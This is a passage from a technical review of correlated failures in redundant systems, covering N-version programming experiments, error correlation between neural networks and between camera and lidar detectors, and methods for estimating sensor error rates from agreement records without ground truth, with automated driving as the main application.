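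Berk and colleagues calculate driving time instead, for three identical sensors with a majority vote. The target is less than one safety-relevant error in ten million hours, shown with 95% probability by a test drive without any errors:

| Correlation between sensor errors | Test drive needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 hours |
| 1 | 19.2 million hours (about 2,200 years) |

The system is very sensitive to small correlations because each sensor is rarely wrong. If each sensor meets the target of one error in ten million hours by itself, a correlation of 0.00001 makes the system's error rate about seven million times as high as it would be if the sensors were independent. The system still has only about three errors per trillion hours, far fewer than a single sensor. The danger is in using the error rate for independent sensors to justify a short test.

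Berk and colleagues conclude that the problem shifts to demonstrating a low correlation, but leave open how much testing this requires. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate the amount for two subsystems. If the system's failure probability must be below p_tol, each subsystem may fail with probability √p_tol, but the correlation between them must also be no more than about √p_tol. The uncertainty in a correlation measured on N frames is roughly 1/√N, so reducing it to √p_tol requires about 1/p_tol frames, multiplied by a factor between 3 and 14 that depends on the required confidence.

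Showing that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. In the example with a target of one in a million, engineers would need roughly three million frames to show that the correlation is below 0.001. The same number of frames without a coincident failure would show that the system meets the target.

Concentrating tests on difficult scenes could reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose two channels can fail together only in 1% of scenes, and engineers know which ones. To show that the overall rate of coincident failure is below 10⁻⁴, they need about 300 frames from those scenes with no coincident failure, instead of 30,000 random frames. However, they must also be certain that the channels never fail together in the other 99% of scenes.

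Gottschalk and colleagues choose not to make a similar reduction by leaving out frames that seem harmless. They note that fatal accidents with automated driving systems have begun in situations that people would not consider critical, and they argue that a direct measurement of safety should not depend on an unproved assumption about which situations are dangerous. Knowledge of the sensors' physics can support such an assumption. For example, darkness does not affect a lidar, because it supplies its own light. But this knowledge is much less useful for predicting which scenes will cause errors in the neural network that interprets the lidar's signal.

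## Experiments on whether separately built channels fail together

Researchers have run many separately written versions of a program, or several neural networks, on the same inputs and counted how often two or more were wrong at once. These counts show how much more often the versions or networks fail together than they would if their failures were independent, an amount that Eckhardt and Lee's model doesn't give.

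Such a count requires ground truth. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two earlier experiments that treated an output as correct whenever both programs agreed on it, so any mistake the programs shared would have passed as a correct answer.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked students in graduate and final-year classes at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same requirements document. They received 27 versions, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Each version reads simulated radar echoes and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile. To do this, it checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produces 241 true-or-false outputs.

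The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, but they could consult any textbook, as programmers at separate companies might. They all used a supplied function to compare decimal numbers, so that harmless rounding differences would not count as failures. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program, because a common set would have filtered out mistakes that several programs shared.

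They then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier project. A version failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was about 0.0007, and the worst program failed on less than 1% of the inputs.

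To test for independence, Knight and Leveson used each version's observed failure rate as its failure probability pᵢ. If the versions fail independently, the probabilities that none fails, exactly one fails and more than one fails on a given input are

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇),

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)],

P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

If the program versions failed independently, the published failure counts would imply about 127 coincident failures in a million tests, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post on the experiment. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, which is 100.51 standard deviations above that prediction. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

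| Versions that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The failures of some pairs of programs overlapped almost completely. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Two independent programs with these failure rates would be expected to fail together 0.3 times in a million tests.

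The students had made some of the same mistakes. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle at one of the points and check whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student left out the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

Another shared mistake caused far fewer coincident failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson later found that mistakes in unrelated parts of two programs could also make both fail on the same input. Reading the code for shared mistakes is therefore a poor substitute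 for counting coincident failures.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. They claimed only that N-version programming may improve reliability less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it fails to improve reliability.

### The criticisms and the reply

Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticised the experiment for several years. They mainly argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the mistakes. They cited an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, with six versions in six programming languages. Of the 82 faults that the teams removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

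In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson respond that counting identical faults does not test independence. Such a test needs the number of inputs on which several versions fail, and the UCLA researchers had not published that number.

The critics also considered the programs too small, the programmers too inexperienced and the 200-case test too short for critical software. Knight and Leveson answer that the 200 cases were only an entry check, run after the students' own testing, and that the programs in both experiments were small by industrial standards. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and theirs was six, but they argue that the UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and so left less room for diversity. They accept that using students is a weakness, one that all these experiments share.

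The best evidence offered against the critics is a NASA experiment with 20 program versions. Its development method was close to the one the critics recommended, and Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team. Its results also led researchers to reject the hypothesis that the versions fail independently.

Joseph also objected to how Knight and Leveson counted failures, a point that matters for agreement checks. They counted a voting system as failed whenever most of its versions were wrong, even if the wrong outputs differed. Joseph argued that the system gives a wrong answer only if the errors match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that has to keep working has failed whether or not the errors match.

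Only matching errors endanger a car that can stop when its channels disagree, so for such a car the 1,255 coincident failures would be an upper limit on the dangerous cases. But each output in this experiment was either true or false, so two versions that were wrong about the same output gave the same wrong answer. The results did not change when Knight and Leveson repeated the vote separately for each output.

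### How much voting still helps

In the 1986 experiment, a majority vote among three versions failed an average of 40 times per million tests, about a seventeenth of the rate for a single version. If the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, the vote would have failed only about once per million tests.

The NASA experiment had a similar result. Knight and Leveson quote average failure rates of 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, a 30-fold improvement. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a paper on the NASA programs, explains that engineers had hoped for more because hardware parts that wear out tend to fail independently, so redundant hardware can be far more reliable than its parts. Software fails because of design faults rather than wear, so the same conclusion does not automatically apply to it.

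Better testing would catch some shared faults, as the critics had argued. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults across 20 versions. Fewer than 12% of these faults occurred in similar form in several versions, but one kind affected as many as 14 of the 20. Most of the shared faults were trivial and easy to find with proper testing. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

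In 2002, 34 teams of students in Hong Kong wrote the same program as in the NASA experiment, this time from a corrected specification. The program estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight redundant sensors, some of which may have failed. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, tested the 34 versions on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty versions never failed, and one failed only twice. The other three form these pairs:

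| Pair of versions | Coincident failures predicted by independence | Coincident failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 29 | 17 | 0 |
| 22 and 34 | 8 | 25 |
| 29 and 34 | 37 | 32 |
| All three pairs | 63 | 57 |

The total is close to what independence predicts, but only because the pairs deviate in opposite directions. Versions 22 and 34 failed together three times as often as independent programs would, while versions 22 and 29 never failed together because their failures occurred under different combinations of sensor faults. The second pair fits the favourable case that Littlewood and Miller's model allows, where inputs that are hard for one version are easy for the other. The evidence for that case here comes from three of the 34 programs.

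Cai and colleagues calculate that a vote among three versions is 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as a single version. That range is too high because they divide the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three, as if each failure affected only one group. Each pair of versions belongs to 32 groups and can outvote the third member in all of them. The corrected average is 0.3 failures per group in 100,000 tests, compared with 139 for a single version, so a vote is about 460 times as reliable.

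Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, analysed 89,402 programs written for 60 specifications. Pairs of programs in different programming languages did slightly better than pairs in the same language.

In 2026, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, using programs that AI systems wrote from the original specification. Each of 23 models wrote a program in each of three languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. On a million inputs, there were 429 coincident failures, while 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Both programs failed at least once in 146 pairs written in different languages, and in 81 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

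Most of these failures had the same cause. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. They fit if the smallest circle that encloses them is no larger than that, but many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger.

Voting among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. It worked best against mistakes that only one program made. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. That maximum came from the shared mistake, since each of the three languages had 419 inputs on which at least two of its programs failed.

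Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. This is weaker evidence for voting than it seems, because 27 of the 48 programs never failed. In 10,296 of the groups, at least two members never failed, so the third could never outvote them. Of the remaining 7,000 groups, only 1,548 (22%) completed the million tests without a failure.

### Neural networks that learn the same task

Neural networks learn from examples, so their designers can vary the training data as well as the program. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on two standard image datasets, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories).

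The experiment varied whether the two networks learned from the same images or from separate halves of the collection, whether they had the same number of layers, and whether they started from the same kind of random settings. Each of the eight combinations was trained ten times. The number of layers and the starting settings made almost no difference to the correlation between the networks' errors. Training on separate images lowered the correlation but also made the networks less accurate.

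The table compares pairs that shared all three choices with pairs that shared none. The last column applies the earlier formula for two correlated networks to the correlation and the accuracy.

| Images | Choices shared | Error correlation | Average accuracy | Both networks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | all | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% |
| EMNIST | none | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | all | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
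| CIFAR-10 | none | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% |

The two networks had a lower correlation when they shared nothing, but they did not fail together less often. On EMNIST, both were wrong equally often whether or not they shared anything. On CIFAR-10, both were wrong more often when they shared nothing, so a designer who looked only at the correlation would have chosen the worse pair.

Gottschalk and colleagues also checked whether image difficulty accounts for the correlation. They sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. If uncertainty fully captured difficulty, errors within a group would be nearly independent. The correlation fell to about 0.25 in the group where the networks were most uncertain, still too high to count as independence, and was close to 1 in the group where they were most certain. When both networks were confident, an error by one almost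 always came with an error by the other, so a monitor that requires confidence as well as agreement would still miss most of these errors.

They then tried to train the networks to make different mistakes. Whenever one network gives a wrong answer, an extra penalty of

−λ log(1 − q)

applies to the other, where q is the probability that the other network assigns to that same wrong answer. The weight λ sets how strongly the training pushes the networks apart.

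At λ = 200, the correlation fell below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. With a milder penalty of λ = 7.5, the correlation was around 0.5, and the two networks' combined answer was almost one percentage point more accurate than the original 93.5%. Another penalty produced a negative correlation but improved the combined accuracy by less.

Larger groups of networks had the same problem. Five ordinary networks, each about 91% accurate on EMNIST, were all wrong on about 4% of the images. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on about six images in a million.

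Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by rotating three-dimensional handwritten digits to five angles and giving each of five networks a flat picture from a different angle. The average correlation between the networks' errors was only 0.24. But each network was also less accurate, at 70% to 82%, so the different views may not be the only reason for the lower correlation. All five networks were wrong on about 3% of the digits, roughly 30 times as often as if their errors had been independent. Training the networks to make different mistakes brought no further benefit.

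Gottschalk and colleagues call these results preliminary and warn that they do not apply directly to a camera, a lidar and a radar. Five views of a digit come from one set of points, whereas a camera and a lidar measure different physical properties. Recognising a letter is also far easier than finding a pedestrian in traffic.

### Camera and lidar on recorded drives

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) made the corresponding measurement with real sensors in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives in which people have marked the objects. For each of 187,544 marked objects, they recorded whether both detectors found it, only one did, or neither did.

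Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects. The camera alone found 8.6%, the lidar alone found 22.4%, and neither found the other 31.2%. If the misses were independent, both detectors would have missed only 21.3%. The correlation between their misses is about 0.40. This is much lower than for two networks that see the same image, but far too high for engineers to treat the channels as independent.

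| Distance of the object | Missed by camera | Missed by lidar | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

Distance explains some of the shared misses, because a distant object covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses. There must be other causes too, since the two detectors missed the same objects more often than independence predicts at every distance. Within 10 m, the lidar detector missed 28% of the objects that the camera detector had missed, compared with 16% of all objects at that range.

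A monitor that compared the two detectors' lists would flag the 31.0% of objects that only one detector found, but not the 31.2% that neither found. Disagreement therefore reveals about half of the objects that at least one detector missed.

These percentages are not accident risks or the miss rates of a working vehicle, because the collection includes many distant objects that a car does not yet have to react to, and the experiment scores each moment separately, whereas a vehicle can use what it detected earlier. A detection also counts only if the overlap between its outline and the marked outline, seen from above, is more than 30% of their combined area, so a detector that detects a pedestrian but places the outline half a metre off may be recorded as missing them.

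The joint misses were fairly predictable. Among distant pedestrians with few lidar returns, 82% were missed by both detectors. A program that used properties such as distance, size and the number of lidar returns could identify joint misses better than it could identify any other outcome. Engineers could use such patterns to decide where to concentrate their tests, although the patterns describe only the conditions in the recordings.

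Cao and colleagues found that stronger detectors reduced the share of joint misses, so their results are specific to the pair of camera and lidar detectors they tested. They did not include radar. They left out weather because a label such as "rain" applies to a whole scene and can't explain why a camera detects one pedestrian and misses another in the same scene. Their correlation of 0.40 therefore cannot show how the sensors would fail together in fog.

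*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of sensor faults, gives reasons to expect results to vary with conditions. Direct sunlight can blind a camera while radar keeps measuring distances correctly. However, a calibration fault can shift the positions a system calculates even though each sensor appears healthy, and a software delay can corrupt the data before the system combines it. The paper does not measure how often such faults coincide.

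These experiments also did not measure the effect of shared labels. Gottschalk and colleagues used separate halves of the same collection, labelled under the same rules. Cao and colleagues exchanged one detector for another but did not change the labels. A related question is open for ordinary software. According to Shape of Code, people often blame shared mistakes on a shared specification, but no published study is known to have tested this.

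Security researchers have also shown that one physical object designed to interfere with sensors can make camera and lidar detection fail at the same time. Using sensors with different physics therefore doesn't rule out a single object making both channels faulty.

### From measured rates to the rates that safety needs

Experiments can refute independence fairly easily when failures are common. Knight and Leveson refuted it because their versions failed often enough to produce over a thousand coincident failures. If each of the 27 versions had failed only once in a million tests, independence would have predicted 0.00035 coincident failures in the whole experiment. Even if the true rate had been ten times the predicted one, as it was in 1986, the researchers would almost certainly have seen no coincident failures and could not have told whether the versions failed independently.

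Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for software that must be extremely reliable. They also consider the informal arguments for independence too weak to support it as an axiom. Knight and Leveson cite a target of at most one failure in a billion hours for critical aircraft systems. A million tests without a coincident failure would show only that the rate of such failures is below about three per million tests.

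A correlation measured at high error rates may change as the channels improve. Knight and Leveson suggest that shared mistakes may be more likely than others to survive debugging and testing, in which case the correlation would rise.

Suppose two channels are each wrong in 1% of frames and both are wrong in 0.1%. The correlation between their errors is about 0.09. If the developers remove nine-tenths of the errors that only one channel makes, each channel's error rate falls to 0.19%, about a fifth of what it was. Both channels are still wrong in 0.1% of frames, but the correlation rises to about 0.5.

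## Estimating channel errors from agreement records without ground truth

A fleet of ordinary cars records far more driving than people can label by hand. The unlabelled recordings still show how often each pair of channels agreed. If there are at least three channels and their errors are independent, engineers can calculate each channel's error rate from these agreement rates.

### Three channels and two possible answers

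Suppose several channels monitor the same zone in front of a car, and each reports either "obstacle" or "clear". Channel i is right with probability πᵢ, its accuracy. In the simplest model, the channels err independently and their errors are symmetric, meaning that each channel is equally accurate whether or not there is an obstacle.

Two channels then agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

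a₁₂ = π₁π₂ + (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂).

Doubling this and subtracting 1 turns it into a product:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1).

Write c₁₂ for 2a₁₂ − 1 and rᵢ for 2πᵢ − 1, which is 0 for a channel that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Two channels give one equation, c₁₂ = r₁r₂, with two unknowns. A third channel adds one unknown and two equations, c₁₃ = r₁r₃ and c₂₃ = r₂r₃. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels r₂ and r₃, so

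r₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃ and π₁ = ½ + ½√(c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃).

If the accuracies are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, channel 1 agrees with each of the others in 86% of cases, and channels 2 and 3 agree with each other in 82%. An engineer who knows only these rates can calculate c₁₂ = c₁₃ = 0.72 and c₂₃ = 0.64. Then r₁² = 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.64 = 0.81, so r₁ = 0.9 and π₁ = 0.95. The same steps give an accuracy of 0.90 for channels 2 and 3.

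The square root also has a negative value, because three channels with accuracies of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10 would agree exactly as often. To rule this out, the engineer has to assume that the channels are right more often than wrong.

With only two channels, the agreement rate still gives a lower bound on each channel's accuracy. Since neither r₁ nor r₂ can exceed 1, r₁ is at least c₁₂, and likewise r₂, so each channel's accuracy is at least a₁₂. Two independent channels that agree in 86% of cases are each right at least 86% of the time, provided both are better than guessing.

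A simpler method treats the majority's answer as the truth and counts a channel as wrong whenever the other two outvote it. In the example, channel 1 is outvoted in 5% of cases and channels 2 and 3 in 9% each, close to their true error rates of 5%, 10% and 10%. The formula corrects for cases where the majority is wrong by coincidence, but its estimates still depend mainly on how often each channel is outvoted.

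### How shared errors distort the estimates

If all three channels make the same error in 5% of cases and behave as before in the other 95%, channel 1's true accuracy falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.903. Its agreement rate with each of the others rises to 0.95 × 0.86 + 0.05 = 0.867, and the rate between channels 2 and 3 rises to 0.829. The formula then gives an estimated accuracy of about 0.952 for channel 1.

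| Extra errors | Channel 1: true accuracy | Channel 1: estimate | Channels 2 and 3: true accuracy | Channels 2 and 3: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| All three share an error in 5% of cases | 0.903 | 0.952 | 0.855 | 0.906 |
| Only channels 2 and 3 share an error in 5% of cases | 0.950 | 0.894 | 0.855 | 0.906 |

In the middle row, every channel has become less accurate, but every accuracy estimate has gone up. Channel 1 is now wrong almost 10% of the time, twice the estimated rate. In the bottom row, the method ranks the best channel last. This could happen if channels 2 and 3 were cameras that fail together in fog and outvote channel 1, a radar.

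A longer record would not correct these estimates, because the agreement rates in the middle row are exactly those that three independent channels with accuracies of 0.952, 0.906 and 0.906 would produce. When all the channels make the same error, they still agree, so the record does not reveal it.

A fourth channel allows a test for some kinds of dependence, because four channels have six agreement rates but only four unknown accuracies. If the errors are independent, the products c₁₂c₃₄, c₁₃c₂₄ and c₁₄c₂₃ must be equal, so a difference too large to be chance disproves the model. But if the fourth channel is as accurate as channels 2 and 3 and shares the error in the middle row, the three products are still equal and the test does not detect the shared error.

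*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) describes another way to detect dependence. It estimates accuracies with a formula that assumes the channels are independent, and sometimes the results are impossible. For example, if channel 1 agrees with each of the other two 95% of the time, and those two agree with each other 90% of the time, the formula gives channel 1 an accuracy of 100.3%, so the three channels cannot be independent. Counting how often each channel is outvoted cannot reveal dependence this way, because it always gives plausible accuracies, even when its assumptions are badly wrong.

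Corrada-Emmanuel used such failures to discard unsuitable groups of three classifiers on three standard datasets. The remaining groups' estimates were sometimes within 1% of the truth, but even small correlations were still difficult to handle. The formula is also very sensitive to small correlations in some cases. In the symmetric version, this happens when channels 2 and 3 do little better than guessing, because c₂₃ is then close to zero and dividing by it magnifies any small violation of independence.

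### What the main methods assume

Dawid and Skene published an early version of the idea in 1979, in *Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm*. They wanted to use doctors' judgements alone to estimate how often the doctors were wrong. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the right answers and uses it to estimate each observer's error rates. It then uses those rates to update the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

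Dawid and Skene's method allows asymmetric errors, so an observer may miss real cases more often than it raises false alarms. The method requires conditional independence, meaning that among cases with the same true answer, knowing one observer's answer doesn't help predict another's. This is a strong requirement for perception because differences in difficulty between scenes are enough to correlate the channels' failures, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

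When three channels each give one of two answers, the unknowns are the share of cases with an obstacle and two error rates for each channel, seven in total. The eight possible patterns of answers have frequencies that must add up to 1, so the record supplies seven independent numbers. Corrada-Emmanuel solves the equations directly and proves that they have exactly two solutions, one of which is correct if the errors are independent. Finding the unknowns uses all seven numbers, so none is left to estimate a correlation between the channels' errors.

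In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) estimate error rates from agreement rates, as in the simple derivation. For three classifiers with independent errors, they solve for the error rates directly. When the errors may be dependent, they search for the joint error rates that fit the observed agreement and are as close to independence as possible. This relaxes the independence assumption but still favours the explanation with the fewest shared errors. On two real datasets, their estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracy. A Bayesian version by Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell (2016) reached similar precision.

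Corrada-Emmanuel accepts their general equations but disputes the solution for independent errors, which he says relies on an impossible factorisation. Multiplying overall error rates can indeed fail when errors are not symmetric. Suppose three detectors each miss 30% of obstacles and raise a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, half of all scenes contain an obstacle, and the errors are independent given the truth. Each detector is wrong in 15.5% of cases, but the symmetric formula gives 12.6%. The detectors are wrong together more often than the product of their overall error rates, because all their misses occur in the half of scenes that contain an obstacle.

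*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) extends the idea to more than two possible answers and to measures of error other than right and wrong. It assumes that a model's input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent given the true answer. It also assumes that the model's loss, a numerical score for how bad its prediction is, is a sum of one term per view. Under these assumptions, the new data can be very different from the training data, and the amount of new data needed grows roughly with the cube of the number of possible answers.

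Steinhardt and Liang tested this on images of handwritten digits that they had altered to satisfy the assumption. They built each image from three random pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They dimmed parts of the test images so that these no longer resembled the training images. The method estimated the model's error accurately from 10,000 unlabelled test images. This result confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that natural images satisfy the assumption, which Steinhardt and Liang call the most restrictive part of their framework.

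The method also allows the views to be independent given a more detailed description of the case, such as which of several ways of writing a 4 the writer used. For a car, the description might be "obstacle in fog" rather than "obstacle". The method can separate these descriptions only if each produces a distinct pattern of outputs. If fog makes every channel respond to an obstacle exactly as it would to an empty road, the method cannot distinguish the two.

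The error from ignoring dependence is easiest to quantify when there are many channels. Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, study the three-channel formula applied to m sources of labels, such as simple rules written by experts. They prove that ignoring d dependencies between pairs of sources can cause an error of up to the order of d/m, which doesn't shrink with more unlabelled data.

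Chen and colleagues reduce this error by estimating each source's accuracy with every possible pair of partners and taking the median. This works if most of the pairs are free of dependence. On real data, their model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 64.8 without labels and 68.1 with the correction, compared with 71.8 with the same amount of labelled data. With three channels, each channel has only one pair of partners, so there is no median to take. The correction fails if fog affects every channel, however many there are.

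### Tests with road sensors

Berk and colleagues, whose calculations of test effort depended on the correlation between sensors, also asked whether fleet recordings could replace a reference sensor. In *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2018), a German conference paper on proving that vehicle perception is reliable, Berk, Schubert and colleagues choose a limited zone around the vehicle and record, at each time step, which sensors report at least one object there.

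The method estimates two numbers for each sensor: the probability that it detects an object when there is one, and the probability of a false alarm when there is none. It also estimates how often the zone contains an object. If p is that share, the probability of a pattern y, such as "camera yes, lidar yes, radar no", is

P(y) = p × P(y | object) + (1 − p) × P(y | no object).

Bayesian estimation then starts from prior assumptions about the values and finds those that best explain how often each pattern occurred. Additional parameters can describe how the sensors' errors depend on each other.

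Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, tested this approach on synthetic data with known errors. It estimated the sensors' reliability correctly when the statistical model of the sensors' errors and dependence was adequate. The researchers' main concern is that engineers would have to check the model's adequacy without ground truth. They developed the method further in *Exploiting Redundancy for Reliability Analysis of Sensor Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles* (2020).

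With more sensors, agreement records can support a model that includes dependence between errors. Five sensors produce 32 patterns and therefore 31 independent frequencies, while the model with independent errors has only 11 unknowns. However, the records cannot reveal one kind of shared error, no matter how many sensors there are. Suppose that 20% of frames contain an object, but no sensor responds to it in a quarter of those frames. In the rest, each sensor detects it 98% of the time. The record then looks exactly as if 15% of frames contained an object and each sensor detected 98% of them, although each sensor's true detection rate is about 74%.

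The problem also occurs in practice. Cao and colleagues' camera and lidar detectors both missed 31% of the marked objects, though they missed a smaller share of those near the vehicle.

Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021), in *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*, moved from simulated to real data. They chose an area that five sensors could all see and matched the objects the sensors reported. They estimated the sensors' reliabilities from the pattern of detections, then compared the estimates with reliabilities measured against ground truth from a high-resolution lidar and human labelling. The estimates did not match the measured values exactly but were of the same order of magnitude.

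That is encouraging for a method that uses no labels, but too imprecise for most safety arguments. An estimated miss rate of 1% would count as the right order of magnitude if the true rate were 3%, but with three independent sensors and a majority vote, it would make the calculated rate of wrong majorities about nine times too low, even before considering shared errors.

How the data is prepared also affects the result. In a companion paper, *Associating sensor data and reference truth labels* (2021), Kryda and colleagues track objects over time, group nearby tracks from different sensors, and then convert each group into yes-or-no data. If the software fails to group two correct detections of the same car, the method records a disagreement where there was none.

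Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, applied such a procedure to the Waymo dataset, a collection of recorded drives. Some estimates were close to the sensors' reliabilities, but they were not robust to changes in the procedure's parameters. An engineer without ground truth would have no direct way to know which settings gave the close estimates.

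In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, posted in October 2026, Yang, Ding and colleagues used the same kind of model to study whether lane-keeping systems in production cars alert the driver when they can't detect the lane markings. They analysed 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 vehicle models from three manufacturers, taken from a collection of difficult drives. They had no record of when the markings were hard to see, so they combined three signals: the status shown to the driver, the confidence of a separate camera system, and strong steering by the driver in the next three seconds.

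Assuming independent errors, they estimated that the markings were hard to see in 13% of seconds:

| Signal | Share of hard-to-see seconds that it flagged | Share of other seconds that it correctly left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Status shown to the driver | 47% | 84% |
| Separate camera system | 80% | 99% |
| Strong steering | 29% | 94% |

Yang and colleagues recognised that a scene that is difficult for the car's camera may also be difficult for the separate camera. Three signals are too few to estimate the resulting correlation between the two cameras, so they set it to 25%, 50% and 100% of its largest possible value and repeated the calculation. The estimate of 47% fell to between 39% and 45%. For Honda, the make with the most complete reporting, it fell from 79% to as low as 58%. This shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumed correlation, but not which assumption is right.

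Curves may also affect both the separate camera and the driver's steering, regardless of the markings. The camera's confidence was lower on sharper curves, where drivers also have to steer more. Once Yang and colleagues allowed for the steering the road required, strong steering was no longer significantly more common after the camera lost confidence. If curves link these two signals, the model may overrate both and underrate the status display, as it did with channel 1 in the bottom row of the earlier table.

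A more direct comparison doesn't need the model. In half of the periods when the camera's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the car never alerted its driver that it had lost the lane. This is strong evidence that the two systems often disagree, but the camera's confidence is not ground truth either.

### Disagreement between trained models

Machine-learning researchers have also tried to estimate error from disagreement between networks trained for the same task. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random choices. On new unlabelled data of the same kind, the two networks disagreed on about the same share of cases as each got wrong.

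The proposed explanation is calibration. Suppose we train many such networks and let them vote. In a calibrated group, answers that get 80% of the votes are right 80% of the time. When there are two possible answers and the vote splits 80/20, a randomly chosen network is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 0.32.

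This result requires calibration instead of independent errors. If every network mistakes spray for a solid object, the networks always agree in those scenes and are always wrong. Calibration on ordinary roads gives little reason to expect calibration in conditions missing from the training data.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) address changed conditions in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. They start with a model whose error is known from labelled data in the original conditions. They then train a second model, a critic, to agree with the first one in the original conditions and disagree with it as much as possible in the new ones. Apart from an allowance for limited data, the bound is

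new error ≤ old error + disagreement in new conditions − disagreement in old conditions.

Suppose a detector is wrong in 2% of dry scenes, and a critic disagrees with it in 1% of dry scenes and 12% of rainy ones. The bound on the detector's error in rain is then 2% + 12% − 1% = 13%, and calculating it requires no labels from rainy scenes.

The bound holds if the detector's true error rate rises by no more than the critic's disagreement does, here 11 percentage points. The word "almost" in the title refers to this assumption, which unlabelled data cannot confirm. Searching for the most damaging disagreement is more cautious than relying on two similar networks to disagree by chance. But the search covers only critics of a chosen type, and rain may cause errors that none of them can reproduce.

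More recent work applies similar ideas to object detection. Yang and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Yoo and colleagues that estimates a detector's accuracy from how consistent its predictions are on unlabelled data. The method uses only one model, so it has no second sensor to expose errors that the model makes consistently.

### From an average error rate to the estimate in hand

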